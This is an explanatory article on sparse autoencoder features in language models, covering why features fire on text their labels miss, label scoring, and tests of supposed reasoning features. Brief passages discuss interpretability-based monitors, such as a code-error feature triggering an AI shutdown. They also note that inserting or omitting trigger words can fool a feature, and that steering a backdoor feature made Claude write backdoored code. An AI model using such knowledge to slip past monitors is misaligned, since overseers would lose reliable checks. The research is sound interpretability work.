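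### Shared ideas: code errors and hidden cameras

The features that Templeton and colleagues present as successes respond to varied inputs too. They began one investigation with a short Python function that misspells a variable as "rihgt". A feature in their smallest SAE fired almost continuously from the misspelling onwards. They then varied the input to find out what it was responding to:

1. It fired on similar bugs in C and Scheme, so it isn't specific to Python.
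2. It did not fire on spelling mistakes in English prose, so it isn't a general detector of typos.
3. It fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions, so it isn't limited to typos in code.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" concludes that the feature represents a broad variety of code errors, though not necessarily all of them. Steering supports this. Turning the feature up on correct code made Claude predict an error message. Turning it down on faulty code made Claude predict the output the code would have given without the bug.

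This is a far better case than any of the Llama ones, because the second step rules out surface form as an alternative explanation. A division by zero and a misspelled variable have no text in common, but both will make the program fail.

Security features respond to an even wider range of inputs. Some respond both to vulnerable code and to abstract discussion of vulnerabilities, which Templeton and colleagues give as an example of features covering both the concrete and the abstract. Two security features also respond to images, even though the SAEs were trained only on text. One fires on insecure code and on pictures of people bypassing security measures. The other fires on discussions of backdoors, which are secret ways into a computer system, and on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, advertisements for software that records keystrokes, and jewellery with a USB drive inside.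 Turning up the backdoor feature made Claude write a program with a backdoor.

Templeton and colleagues chose their image examples by hand, mostly from Wikimedia Commons. They illustrate most features with inputs drawn from the 20 that activate the feature most strongly. These examples show that a feature can respond to an idea in a very different form, but they don't show what else it responds to.

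The 2024 forum post *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that naming a feature after its strongest examples gives a false sense of security. It notes that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the text is typically irrelevant to the Golden Gate Bridge when the Golden Gate Bridge feature fires. The name fits only at very high activations, which the post estimates by eye from a graph to be under 10% of the total. The post predicts that the code-error feature has the same problem, so using it to trigger the shutdown of an AI system would cause too many false alarms, while raising the threshold would miss real errors.

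Templeton and colleagues agree that their features become less specific as activations weaken. For example, the bridge feature fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. They offer several explanations, including that the model may use a weak activation for a loosely related idea, and add that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most. A commenter on the post makes a similar defence and suggests weighting each firing by its strength before calculating what share of firings fit the feature's name.

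That is a reasonable way to describe what a feature does inside the model, but it doesn't help someone whose monitor treats every firing alike. The post's prediction about the code-error feature is plausible but untested, because Anthropic's graphs cover four other features and the post contains no measurements of this one.

### When is a distant activation a mistake?

We can't always tell whether a feature is generalising or misfiring by checking whether its inputs share a meaning or only a form. The exposure feature is a difficult case, because photographic exposure and exposure to noise both involve something being subjected to an outside influence, which is a shared meaning. Another possible test is whether the shared property is the one the feature's user cares about. The table applies this test to five features, with invented users.

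| Feature | Distant input | Likely shared property | User for whom the firing is correct | User for whom it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | "moral" | Spelling | A researcher studying how Llama handles spelling | A travel company looking for mentions of Morocco |
| Exposure to hazards | Photographic exposure | The word "exposure" | A lexicographer collecting uses of the word | A safety inspector looking for hazards |
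| Wine and coffee | "cup of poison" | Something that a person drinks | A doctor looking for what patients have swallowed | A café owner looking for mentions of drinks to sell |
| Backdoors in code | Picture of a hidden camera | Secret access or spying | An investigator looking for covert surveillance | A programmer checking source code |
| Transit infrastructure | Wormholes | A way of getting from one place to another | A reader looking for means of travel in science fiction | A city planner |

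The criterion gives sensible answers, and it explains why the same behaviour can look like insight in one study and error in another. It also means that whether a feature generalises depends partly on what the user wants to find. The hidden camera is as far from source code as the photographer is from a dangerous workplace, and a programmer looking for backdoors has no use for hidden cameras, just as a safety inspector has no use for photographers. The climate change feature has no row because its firings on ordinary text share no known property that anyone could want.

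The user has to know what property the examples share, and a few examples are rarely enough to identify it. Hidden cameras and backdoors both involve secrecy, but they also both involve spying and appear in writing about security. A picture of a secret passage in a castle would help distinguish between these possibilities.

It is also easy to find a shared property after the fact. Templeton and colleagues' transit feature fires weakly on assembly instructions that say which through-holes to use for which parts. They take this as a sign that weak activations keep some of the feature's meaning, since a through-hole is a sort of passage. It could also be a false alarm caused by the word "through". The same doubt applies to a list feature that Ronge and colleagues count among their successes, which also fires on a dash. Dashes often introduce list items, but the dash in the test passage only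 joins two parts of a sentence.

The criterion therefore works only if the user writes down the property before looking at what the feature fires on. Each firing is then either correct or a false alarm, and the share of correct ones is the feature's precision for that user. This doesn't test the feature's sensitivity, so the doctor might accept the wine and coffee feature after seeing it fire on "cup of poison" and never learn which drinks it misses.

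## Why does a feature fire on text its label does not describe?

For a feature labelled "references to coffee" to fire on "coffin", the SAE must contain a feature that responds to something other than coffee, and the labelling procedure must miss this. Changing the label to "words containing 'coff'" would fix the labelling error, but the feature would still not be a coffee detector.

A better label would remove the mismatch for the exposure feature, because it fires on the word "exposure" in every sense that Ronge and colleagues tried. Relabeling wouldn't fix a feature that mixes several unrelated concepts, since no short description covers them all. The possible causes would also differ in where they make a feature fire and how strongly, so we can compare them with the known cases.

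### Early layers follow the input and late layers the output

In the first layers, few components have added to a token's starting vector. By the last layers, the model has to predict the next token from that same vector. We therefore expect early features to depend mainly on the current token, late features to depend mainly on the next token, and meaning to be easiest to find in the middle layers.

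Sun and colleagues found roughly this order among the dense features of Gemma 2 2B. In the final layer, they counted 114 first-letter features, only 21 of which were dense.

EleutherAI researchers studied how the current token influences feature activation in GPT-2. They picked features whose activation comes mostly from 20 or fewer distinct tokens, placed each of those tokens among 19 random ones, and checked whether the feature still fired. In the early layers, a substantial share of the sampled features fired regardless of the surrounding tokens.

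In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much features depend on particular tokens at every layer of Gemma 3 4B. Their token concentration ratio is the share of a feature's total activation over a sample that falls on its 30 most activating tokens. They also measured how evenly the activation is spread over tokens. On mathematics problems with worked solutions, features in the middle layers had less concentrated and more evenly spread activation than features in early or late layers. Other models showed similar trends.

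The ratio measures how much a feature depends on a small vocabulary, whatever the words have in common, so a high ratio doesn't prove that the feature follows spelling. A feature that responds only to "coffee", "espresso" and "cappuccino" would also have a high ratio, because there are few words for coffee.

The coffee feature that fires on "coffin" is in layer 29 of 32, where features should mostly relate to predicting the next token. The steering results fit this, because the feature's direction seems to promote words that begin with "coff".

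A feature that helps the model predict words starting with "coff" should fire just before such a word. Ronge and colleagues instead report that the feature fires on "coff", when part of the word is already there. It may do both, and measuring its activation on the final "the" of the funeral prompt would help show whether it does.

Depth can't explain all the cases. The Morocco, exposure and wine features are all in layer 18, in the middle of the model, where particular tokens should matter least. Ronge and colleagues also found that the middle layers had the most stable features. Ma and colleagues report a trend across features as a group, so some middle-layer features could still depend heavily on particular tokens.

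Features in later layers are also harder to label from input texts. EleutherAI describes one in Pythia, a small open model, that fires on punctuation marks and words such as prepositions. The words before them have nothing in common, but the tokens the feature promotes include "her", "she" and "herself". A label based only on the firing texts would mention punctuation, but the feature's function seems to be to make female pronouns more likely. EleutherAI calls such features output features and notes that the boundary between them and input features is blurry.

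### Overlapping directions cause weak firing

An SAE with more features than the model has dimensions can't keep all its directions at right angles. Suppose that the directions for coffee and coffins both have length 1 and a cosine of 0.2. The cosine measures overlap, and is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. A text that contains the coffin concept at strength 10, and no coffee at all, then adds to the coffee feature

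$$10 \times 0.2 = 2$$

A text with coffee at strength 10 gives the feature an activation of 10. A monitor with a threshold of 5 would flag the coffee text but not the coffin text.

Training can also remove this interference, because the unwanted firing adds to the sparsity penalty and usually worsens the reconstruction. An encoder offset of −3 would reduce the activation on coffee to 7 and on coffins to zero.

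A feature can also fire on unrelated text that shares a token with the text its label describes. If the feature's direction is the direction of the token "coff", then "coffeeshop" and "coffin" can both contain it at strength 10. Any threshold that removes "coffin" also removes "coffeeshop", so training does not lead the SAE to learn an offset that separates them.

A threshold doesn't always remove interference. If a coffin concept has a cosine of 0.2 with the coffee feature, then at strength 50 it would add 10 to the feature, as much as a normal mention of coffee. Five unrelated concepts, each at strength 10 and with the same cosine, would also add 10 in total.

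An overlap of 0.2 would be very unlikely if the directions were random. The residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and the Llama Scope SAEs have eight times as many features, or 32,768. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a concept at strength 10 would add only 0.16. The largest overlap between one random direction and 32,767 others would be about 0.07.

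Trained feature directions aren't random, and EleutherAI uses the cosine between two features to find pairs with similar meanings. Overlap between directions should therefore mostly cause weak firing on related concepts, such as tea for a coffee feature. It is a poor explanation for why the coffee feature fires on coffins, unless Llama stores similarly spelled words along similar directions, in which case the underlying cause would still be spelling.

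Some evidence supports the prediction about strength. EleutherAI found that weak activations tend to be less related to a feature's apparent meaning, especially in SAEs with fewer features. Bricken and colleagues suspected that some of their features still mixed concepts at low activations. Among the Llama cases, the best candidate for overlap is the well-behaved coffee feature in layer 18, if its apparent response to part of "Coffin" turns out to be weak. Overlap is a poor explanation for the exposure feature, because Ronge and colleagues describe its response to photography as strong.

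### A sparsity penalty can keep a cue and lose the meaning

An abstract concept can appear in many different forms, while a particular word stays the same. Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to show why an SAE might favour the word. They are interested in reasoning. Worked solutions differ in their phrasing and their steps, but many contain a recurring cue such as "wait". The model's vector for a reasoning text is

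$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

where $v_1$ is the direction of the cue and $a$ is its strength. The vector $g$ is the part that varies from text to text, with strength $b$. It spreads at random over $k-1$ other directions, all at right angles to one another and to the cue, and its squared length is 1 on average.

The SAE has to find activations $z$ that make the following sum as small as possible:

$$\|h - Wz\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

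The columns of $W$ are the $k$ directions, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the sparsity penalty, a sum of absolute values known as an L1 penalty. Because the directions are at right angles, each $z_i$ can be solved for separately. If the vector contains direction $i$ at strength $x_i$, the best $z_i$ is $x_i$ moved towards zero by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $|x_i|$ is less than $\lambda/2$.

With $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, each strength shrinks by 0.1. The cue goes from 1 to 0.9, so it keeps $0.9^2$, or 81%, of its energy (its squared length).

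The varied part starts with the same average energy but divides it among many directions. With 100 directions, the typical strength along each is 0.1, so about two thirds of them go to zero and the rest shrink. With 900 directions, the typical strength is about 0.033, and only a direction at more than three times that strength survives. The theorem puts an upper bound on the average share of energy that the varied part keeps:

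$$\text{share kept} \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

The table evaluates this bound for three sizes, next to the exact average for the same model.

| Directions in the varied part | $u$ | Upper bound on share kept | Exact average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 48% | 15% |
| 400 | 2 | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| 900 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.04% |

The cue keeps 81% in every row. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs. If 10 features can be active and the varied part has 900 directions, the varied part keeps at most 19% of its energy on average. At these strengths, the cue is almost always among the features that stay active.

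A feature that forms this way should fire on texts that contain the cue even when the meaning is absent, and miss texts that express the meaning without the cue. Ma and colleagues inserted a few tokens into unrelated text, and many of the supposed reasoning features they tested fired.

Feature 12491 in layer 19, which Ronge and colleagues count as a success, may be a mild case. Its label describes "would have" and other hypothetical expressions. It fires most strongly on "have" after "would", and less on "would be" and "could have". Testing it on hypotheticals that use none of these phrases, as in "had I known", would show whether it responds to the meaning or the wording.

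Ma and colleagues offer the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training. The directions are fixed in the model, although choosing them is most of what training does. The model also has no overlapping directions, and it finds the best activations exactly, whereas a real SAE computes them in one pass through its encoder. The numbers also depend on the strengths. With $b = 3$ instead of 1, the bound for 900 directions rises back to 48%.

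A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the varied part averages out to zero, which makes the cue the only thing the reasoning texts have in common. Mathematically, $v_1$ does not have to be a word. If Llama represents coffee along one stable direction in every language, the theorem also predicts that an SAE will keep that direction. The layer-18 coffee feature responds to Japanese text, which suggests that such a direction exists. The theorem is therefore more relevant to behaviour that takes many forms, such as reasoning, than to coffee or Morocco.

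### Training on separate tokens favours token features

Token-driven features may also arise because SAE training treats every token separately. Each token position contributes one vector to rebuild, and the loss usually weights all positions equally. A frequent token contributes many similar vectors, so a feature that helps to rebuild them lowers the loss each time the token appears.

*Tokenized SAEs* (2025) makes this argument in terms of frequency. Certain short combinations of tokens appear far more often in training text than any specific relation between distant parts of a text. The paper finds that this imbalance affects many features in RES-JB, a public set of medium-sized SAEs. It suggests that these features reflect the statistics of the training text more than anything interesting inside the model. It addresses this by storing one fixed vector for each token and adding it to the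 reconstruction, so that the features only have to account for what the context contributes. With this change, the paper reports better reconstruction when few features are active, and more interesting features.

If this explanation is right, a feature should fire on its token with similar strength in any context. That fits the exposure feature well, and it fits the firing on "coffin" if "coff" is a separate token in Llama. It doesn't fit the wine and coffee feature, which depends on the preceding words.

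Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) tested in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* whether a different training objective produces different features. They argue that in a sentence about photosynthesis, the topic stays the same from one token to the next, while grammatical properties such as "plural noun" change. They reserved a fifth of an SAE's features for stable content and added a loss term that rewards similar activations of these features on neighbouring tokens.

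In a Matryoshka SAE, a subset of the features must also be able to rebuild the vector without the rest. On exam questions, the activations of a Matryoshka SAE mostly grouped tokens by part of speech, while the reserved features of the temporal SAE grouped them by subject and by question. Both SAEs learned from the same model's vectors, so information about subject was available to both. The tendency of ordinary SAEs to represent grammar over topic therefore seems to come at least partly from how researchers train them.

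The comparison somewhat favours the temporal SAE, because every token in an exam question has the same subject and the new loss term rewards features that stay constant from token to token. A feature that stays constant throughout a passage may also be less useful for finding the words that mention coffee. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) adds that temporal SAEs still learn to rebuild individual token vectors and proposes training on longer chunks of text instead.

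### Concepts that appear together can blend

An SAE with too few features for all the concepts in a model can reduce its error by combining concepts that tend to occur together. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) demonstrate this in *Feature Hedging* with an SAE that has only one feature. They trained it on artificial vectors containing up to two concepts, a main one and a companion, which lie at right angles and have strength 1. The main concept appears alone in 20% of the vectors and with its companion in 5%, and the rest contain neither.

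Let the feature's direction contain the main concept in proportion $c$ and the companion in proportion $s$, with $c^2 + s^2 = 1$. If the encoder and decoder share this direction and there are no offsets, the average squared error is

$$0.20\,(1 - c^2) + 0.05\,\big(2 - (c+s)^2\big)$$

A pure feature, with $c = 1$ and $s = 0$, has an error of 0.05. The error is lowest, at about 0.038, when $s$ is 24% of $c$. The trained SAE learned a similar mixture, with about a quarter as much of the companion as of the main concept.

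A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help in this example because the companion appears only when the feature is already firing, so blending it in causes no extra firings to penalize. When Chanin and colleagues let the companion sometimes appear alone, a high enough penalty did prevent the blending. When the two concepts were independent, the feature represented only one of them, even though the SAE was too small to represent both.

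Bricken and colleagues hoped that training SAEs on squared error would avoid the incentive that makes a language model's neurons respond to unrelated inputs. The toy example shows that squared error can also create such an incentive, at least when the SAE is too small and the concepts are correlated.

Real SAEs don't come with a list of true concepts to compare against, so Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to trained SAEs, continued the training, and measured how far the old features' directions moved along the new ones. If an old feature contained part of a new feature's concept, it should lose that part. As controls, they measured movement along random directions and gave a copy of each SAE the same extra training without the new features.

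In Gemma 2 2B, the effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 or fewer features than in bigger ones, but it was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. In one trial, a single feature was added, which turned out to respond to style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost the most was one for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

If blending is the cause, a feature should also fire on concepts that often appear with its main one, usually more weakly. In the toy example, the accompanying concept alone would activate the feature at about a quarter of the usual strength. This fits the layer-18 feature whose label is about coffee's cultural significance but which promotes "tea" almost as much as "coffee", although a mixture this even would require more blending than in the toy example. It doesn't fit the response to coffins, which rarely appear in texts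 about coffee. The Llama Scope SAEs, with 32,768 features, are also in the range where Chanin and colleagues measured relatively little blending, though they tested only smaller models.

Making SAEs bigger doesn't fully solve the problem, because it worsens feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one does.

Features can also divide up a meaning without blending. In a LessWrong post, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe groups of features that fire together more often than chance. One group in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in expressions of quantity. One of its features fires every time, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" feature fires more strongly than the "all of" feature on "many of", but less strongly on "almost all of".

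The "some of" feature's firing on "almost all of" looks like a mistake when the feature is viewed alone, but makes sense when it is viewed with its neighbours. In this case, the label is incomplete because it describes one feature in isolation. Clarke and colleagues found that groups of features that need to be interpreted together become smaller and rarer in larger SAEs, and that most of the features they examined could still be understood individually.

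### Labels come from small samples

Even a feature that always responds to the same thing can get a misleading label if the labelling model sees too few examples. Suppose a feature fires on every word that contains "coff", and that texts about coffee outnumber texts about coffins by 30 to 1. This ratio is only an illustration. The probability that 20 randomly chosen firing texts include no coffin is

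$$\left(\frac{30}{31}\right)^{20} \approx 0.52$$

So in about half of cases the labelling model would see only coffee texts, and "references to coffee" would be a sensible summary. In another 35% of cases, it would see exactly one coffin text, which a model looking for a common theme could easily dismiss as an exception. With 40 texts, the chance of seeing no coffin text falls to 27%. It takes 92 texts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

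Choosing the strongest activations can make this worse. If coffins activate the feature slightly less than coffee does, the 20 strongest texts may not mention coffins at all, no matter how large the collection is. The label would then be narrow, like those Paulo and colleagues saw when they used only the strongest activations.

The climate change feature fires on 96.67% of all tokens, so its label probably didn't come from bad luck in random sampling. Random texts on which it fires are almost the same as random texts in general. If one text in 1,000 mentions climate change, a sample of 20 would include such a text only 2% of the time, and then probably just one. More likely, the labelling model was given the texts with the strongest activations, and many of those were about climate change. It could also have labelled a theme that wasn't there. Comparing the feature's activation strengths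 on different topics would help to decide between these two explanations.

Some labels include the unexpected text, like the layer-1 label that mentions both coffee and coffins. But if a feature blends several concepts or is affected by interference, a larger sample would only make its label longer and vaguer.

### Scores can reward the wrong label

The scoring step meant to catch these errors often tests labels on texts that are too easy. For detection scoring, EleutherAI used 50 texts on which the feature fires and 20 random texts on which it doesn't. Suppose the feature responds to "coff", its label is "references to coffee", and coffee again outnumbers coffins 30 to 1. A perfect scoring model would recognise all the coffee texts, about 48 of the 50, and reject all 20 random texts, assuming none of them mentions coffee. The balanced accuracy, the average of the two success rates, would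 be about 98%.

Omitting coffins lowers the label's score by only about 2 points because coffins make up so few of the feature's firings. A label's score drops much more when the label omits something common. For example, EleutherAI's feature fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". A label that mentions only "don't" would score 75% if half the firings followed "won't".

Labels that are too broad can score even better. The label "the word 'stop'" gives wrong predictions only on sentences such as "the bus stop is closed", and a set of 20 random texts will rarely contain one. EleutherAI says simulation scoring has a similar weakness, because a scoring model can mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation with the true activations. It also concedes that random counterexamples are a weak test of whether a label is too broad, and that this problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features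 become more specific.

Fuzzing was meant to help, but when EleutherAI's researchers checked the results by hand, they found that the scoring model usually failed to recognise the incorrectly marked examples. They suspect the task was too hard for it.

In another method, a language model writes ten new texts from the label, and the score is the number that activate the feature. This can expose a label that is too broad, since some of the sentences written for "the word 'stop'" would not activate the feature. EleutherAI found that a significant fraction of labels did not produce texts that activated their features, though this may have been partly due to the model that wrote the texts. The method can't expose a label that is too narrow, because a text written about coffee is unlikely to mention a coffin.

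## How often do features follow surface cues instead of the concept?

To estimate how often features follow surface cues, researchers have to choose features by a fixed rule, not by hand, and test them all the same way. Ma and colleagues ran the largest such test, using features that looked as if they might represent reasoning, to check their theorem's prediction that SAEs favour recurring cues.

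### Choosing the candidate features

A common way to look for reasoning features is to compare activations on two kinds of text. For reasoning, Ma and colleagues used either worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or answers to general questions with the reasoning written out. For ordinary text, they used a large public collection of web pages. They took 1,000 texts of each kind, cut them to 64 tokens, and recorded each feature's highest activation in each text. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d:

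$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_R - \bar{a}_N}{s}$$

Here $\bar{a}_R$ and $\bar{a}_N$ are the feature's average scores on reasoning and ordinary text, and $s$ is the pooled standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary within each group. If a feature averages 6 on reasoning and 4 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 2.5 in both groups, $d$ is 0.8.

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Even a large effect leaves a lot of overlap between the two groups. If both groups' scores follow a bell curve, a random reasoning text scores higher than a random ordinary text 56% of the time at $d = 0.2$, 64% at 0.5 and 71% at 0.8.

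Ma and colleagues took the 100 features with the highest $d$ as candidates. They repeated this in 22 configurations, though in one of them only 78 features qualified. Fourteen configurations come from testing seven layers with both kinds of reasoning text. Three of those layers are from Gemma 3 4B, three are from Gemma 3 12B, and one is from a Llama model that DeepSeek trained to reason. Six more configurations cover Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. For the last two, they ranked the features of one Gemma 3 layer by measures other than $d$.

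This procedure favours features that respond to surface cues. It scores each feature by its highest activation, so a feature can score well by responding strongly to a single word. It also uses 64-token passages, which are long enough to contain "wait" or "let us consider" but too short for much of an argument. The results therefore apply to features that researchers find by this kind of comparison, and other features may depend less on particular words.

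### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

If a feature represents reasoning, adding a few words typical of reasoning to a web page shouldn't make the feature fire much more. For each candidate feature, Ma and colleagues found the tokens with the highest average activation in the reasoning texts. They inserted three of the top ten into ordinary texts of 64 tokens, at the start, spread through the text, or in place of other words. They also tried short sequences of tokens, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. In total they used eight strategies, each with 500 altered and 500 unaltered texts.

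They calculated $d$ again, this time between altered and unaltered texts, and classified each feature by the strategy that worked best. The table gives the results for the 14 main configurations.

| Group | Effect of the inserted tokens | Average share of candidates | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of 0.8 or more | 44% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% | 6–16% |
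| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% | 14–25% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% | 10–55% |

The study's main result is that between 45% and 90% of candidates respond to the inserted tokens. These percentages are totals for the first three groups, so they include weak effects. The abstract gives the range as covering all 22 configurations, but it covers only the 14 in the table. Across all 22, between 43% and 96% respond, and between 1% and 66% are strongly token-driven.

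The low values come from Gemma 2. In its 2B version, only 1% or 2% of candidates are strongly token-driven, compared with 39% to 66% in Gemma 3 4B. In Llama 3.1 8B, with SAEs from the same Llama Scope set as the coffee features, 83% of candidates respond for mathematics (37% strongly) and 67% for general questions (26% strongly). The rates differ too much between models for any one of them to represent SAEs in general.

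Taking the best of eight strategies could make chance effects look real, but probably rarely does here. With 500 texts in each group, chance alone would produce a $d$ of 0.2 less than once in 1,000 tries, so trying eight strategies should mislabel fewer than 1% of features.

A more serious problem is that Ma and colleagues compare the altered texts with untouched ones, not with texts given random tokens. Some features might respond to any out-of-place words. Inserting tokens at the very start worked best for about 70% of features in the one configuration for which they report position, and features can behave oddly near the start of a text. Repeating the test with random tokens would show how much of the effect depends on the particular words.

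In the same configuration, layer 22 of Gemma 3 12B with mathematics, inserting the tokens raises the average activation from 417 on ordinary text to 550. The average on reasoning text is 558, so insertion closes 94% of the gap. The median rises from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so by that measure insertion closes only about a third of the gap. The averages probably depend heavily on a few features with very large activations. On average, these supposed reasoning features were already quite active on ordinary web pages before insertion.

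### Would a good coffee feature pass?

The 45% to 90% range is not an estimate of how many features fire on the wrong text. If you inserted "coffee", "espresso" and "cappuccino" into a web page about tax law, a good coffee feature should fire, because the page now mentions coffee. It would count as strongly token-driven even though it made no mistake. The test works for reasoning because adding "wait" to the same page adds no reasoning.

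The test can also miss features that depend on particular words. If the words most associated with a feature are already common in web pages, adding three more will barely change its activation, and the test will classify the feature as context-dependent.

There are signs that candidate features follow surface cues. In the main configurations, 30% to 78% of candidates have more than half of their activation on just 30 tokens. For every model and layer, this share is higher for general questions than for mathematics. Yet in six of the seven comparisons, fewer of the general-question candidates are strongly token-driven, possibly because the words that activate them most, such as "first" and "need", are also common in ordinary text.

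### Searching for counterexamples

Ma and colleagues put the context-dependent features through a second test. To count as a genuine reasoning feature, a feature had to meet three criteria:

- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

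They took up to 20 features from each configuration and used Gemini 3 Pro, a language model from Google, to look for violations:

1. Gemini received the feature's favourite tokens and some reasoning texts that activate it strongly, and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting.
2. It wrote five texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the strongest reasoning texts that keep the meaning but avoid the pattern.
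3. The researchers ran these texts through the model under study and measured the feature's activation.
4. They repeated this for up to ten rounds, stopping once they had three valid counterexamples of each kind.
5. Gemini gave a final verdict on the feature.

The thresholds depend on the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning texts. If that maximum is 100, a text without reasoning counts as a counterexample when it activates the feature above 50. A paraphrase counts as one when the activation stays below 5.

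None of the 248 features from the main configurations met the criteria, and Gemini was highly confident in 236 of the verdicts. None of the 126 features tested in the other eight configurations passed either. Counterexamples were easy to find, taking 2.4 rounds on average. The appendix that gives this figure counts 153 features instead of 248 and does not explain the difference.

Feature 13118 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B is typical. It fires strongly on a text about multiplying 63 by 400 in two steps. It also fires strongly on instructions for packing china, with the plates wrapped "separately" and the cups cushioned "individually". It does not fire on a paraphrase about working out the time from half past ten to noon. Gemini concluded that the feature detects the vocabulary of handling things one at a time.

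Some of the counterexamples are debatable. Working out the order in which to pack china is planning, which many people would call reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also change more than the wording. In one text that activates feature 1123, a first-person narrator works out that a problem about Jane's stickers calls for subtraction, but the paraphrase only states how to solve the problem. A feature that tracks the act of working something out should not fire on that paraphrase.

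Gemini also wrote the counterexamples and gave the verdicts, so any mistaken idea it had about what counts as reasoning would affect both. A result of zero would be more convincing if we knew that the procedure can return a positive verdict. We could check this by adapting the criteria to coffee and running the procedure on Llama's well-behaved coffee feature in layer 18.

Some evidence doesn't depend on Gemini. In each of the six Gemma 3 layers, the 100 candidates from mathematics and the 100 from general questions share only 11 to 32 features. A feature for reasoning in general should be on both lists. The overlap may be small because the two datasets involve different kinds of reasoning, but it is at least as likely that their typical phrases differ.

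Ma and colleagues also steered three of the candidates in Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on a mathematics competition did not rise for any of them, and accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. Guessing among the four answers would give 25%, so the steering probably damaged the output. These results are weak evidence about whether the features represent reasoning, and Ma and colleagues don't consider steering a reliable test of it.

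They limit their conclusion to single features chosen by comparing activations. A feature might respond to both a cue and some aspect of reasoning. Information about reasoning might also be spread over many features, or stored in a form that no single feature can capture.

### Can a feature fail this test and still be useful?

The search shows that counterexamples exist, but not how often they occur in normal text. Suppose a feature fires on 450 of 500 reasoning texts and on 25 of 500 others. Its precision is 95%, good enough for sorting documents. Gemini could still produce three texts about packing china that activate it, and the feature would fail the test.

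Such a failure matters more if someone has a reason to manipulate the feature. A person who knows which words activate it can add them to harmless text or leave them out of text they want to hide.

Most of the candidate features would be poor detectors even on ordinary text. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Ma and colleagues also chose the 100 features that best distinguish mathematical reasoning from web text. Given one text of each kind, these features activate more strongly on the reasoning text only about two thirds of the time, on average. This is a better reason not to rely on them individually than Gemini's counterexamples, which were written to trick the features.

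### Words with several meanings

Llama's exposure feature fires on "exposure" whether the text is about photography or dangerous workplaces. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) systematically tests how well features separate such meanings, using 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The shared word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, like "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth.

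For each sentence, they found the feature with the highest activation at the shared word. Ideally, the two sentences in a pair have the same top feature if the word means the same thing in both, and different top features if it doesn't. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which this holds, and chance is 50%. The table shows their results for three public SAEs. The third column follows from the other two because the two kinds of pairs are equally common.

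| Model | Same meaning, same top feature | Different meaning, same top feature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94% | About 62% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 72% | About 70% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 74% | About 70% | 52% |

In all three models, the top feature for a word usually stays the same even when the word's meaning changes. In Pythia and Gemma, the top feature is almost useless for telling whether two uses of a word have the same meaning.

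Despite this result, the SAEs might still separate the two meanings through weaker features. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the most active feature may reflect something unrelated to the word's meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, it could be one of the dense features that follow a token's position or type. The result is more worrying for someone who inspects only the strongest feature at each word.

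Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs on GPT-2 Small to compare designs. Accuracy rose with SAE size up to about 49,000 features, then levelled off. An autoencoder without a sparsity penalty did worse on every measure they compared. They ranked standard ReLU SAEs first, JumpReLU second and TopK last, using a score that combines precision with the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. However, a caption in their appendix puts JumpReLU first, so the ranking is uncertain.

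They found that when a word is used in different senses, its top features differ more often from about the sixth of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers onwards. They also differ more often in SAEs trained on the output of attention than in those trained on the MLP or the residual stream. This makes sense, since attention brings in information from the surrounding words, which settle what a word like "space" means.

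An SAE can score well on the measure behind this finding without distinguishing meanings. If its features fired at random, it would almost never have the same top feature twice, so it would score nearly 100% on pairs with different meanings and nearly zero on pairs with the same meaning. Minegishi and colleagues point this out and recommend scores that count both kinds of pairs. On the combined score, the SAEs trained on attention output do worse than the others, so some of their apparent advantage may come only from inconsistency.

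A spelling feature can also go unnoticed when the top features differ. Minegishi and colleagues looked at which next tokens the top features promote. For "space", the tokens fit the word's meanings well. One feature promotes "flight" and "gravity", and the other promotes "Layout" and "vacated".

For "ball" meaning a dance, the top feature promotes "oons", "istics" and "park". The researchers take "park" as a sign that the feature represents a social gathering. A simpler explanation is that these tokens complete the words "balloons", "ballistics" and "ballpark". If so, the feature helps finish words that start with "ball", much as the layer-29 coffee feature seems to promote words that start with "coff". The two senses of "ball" would still count as a success, because "ball" meaning an object has a different top feature.

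### Rating what a feature fires on

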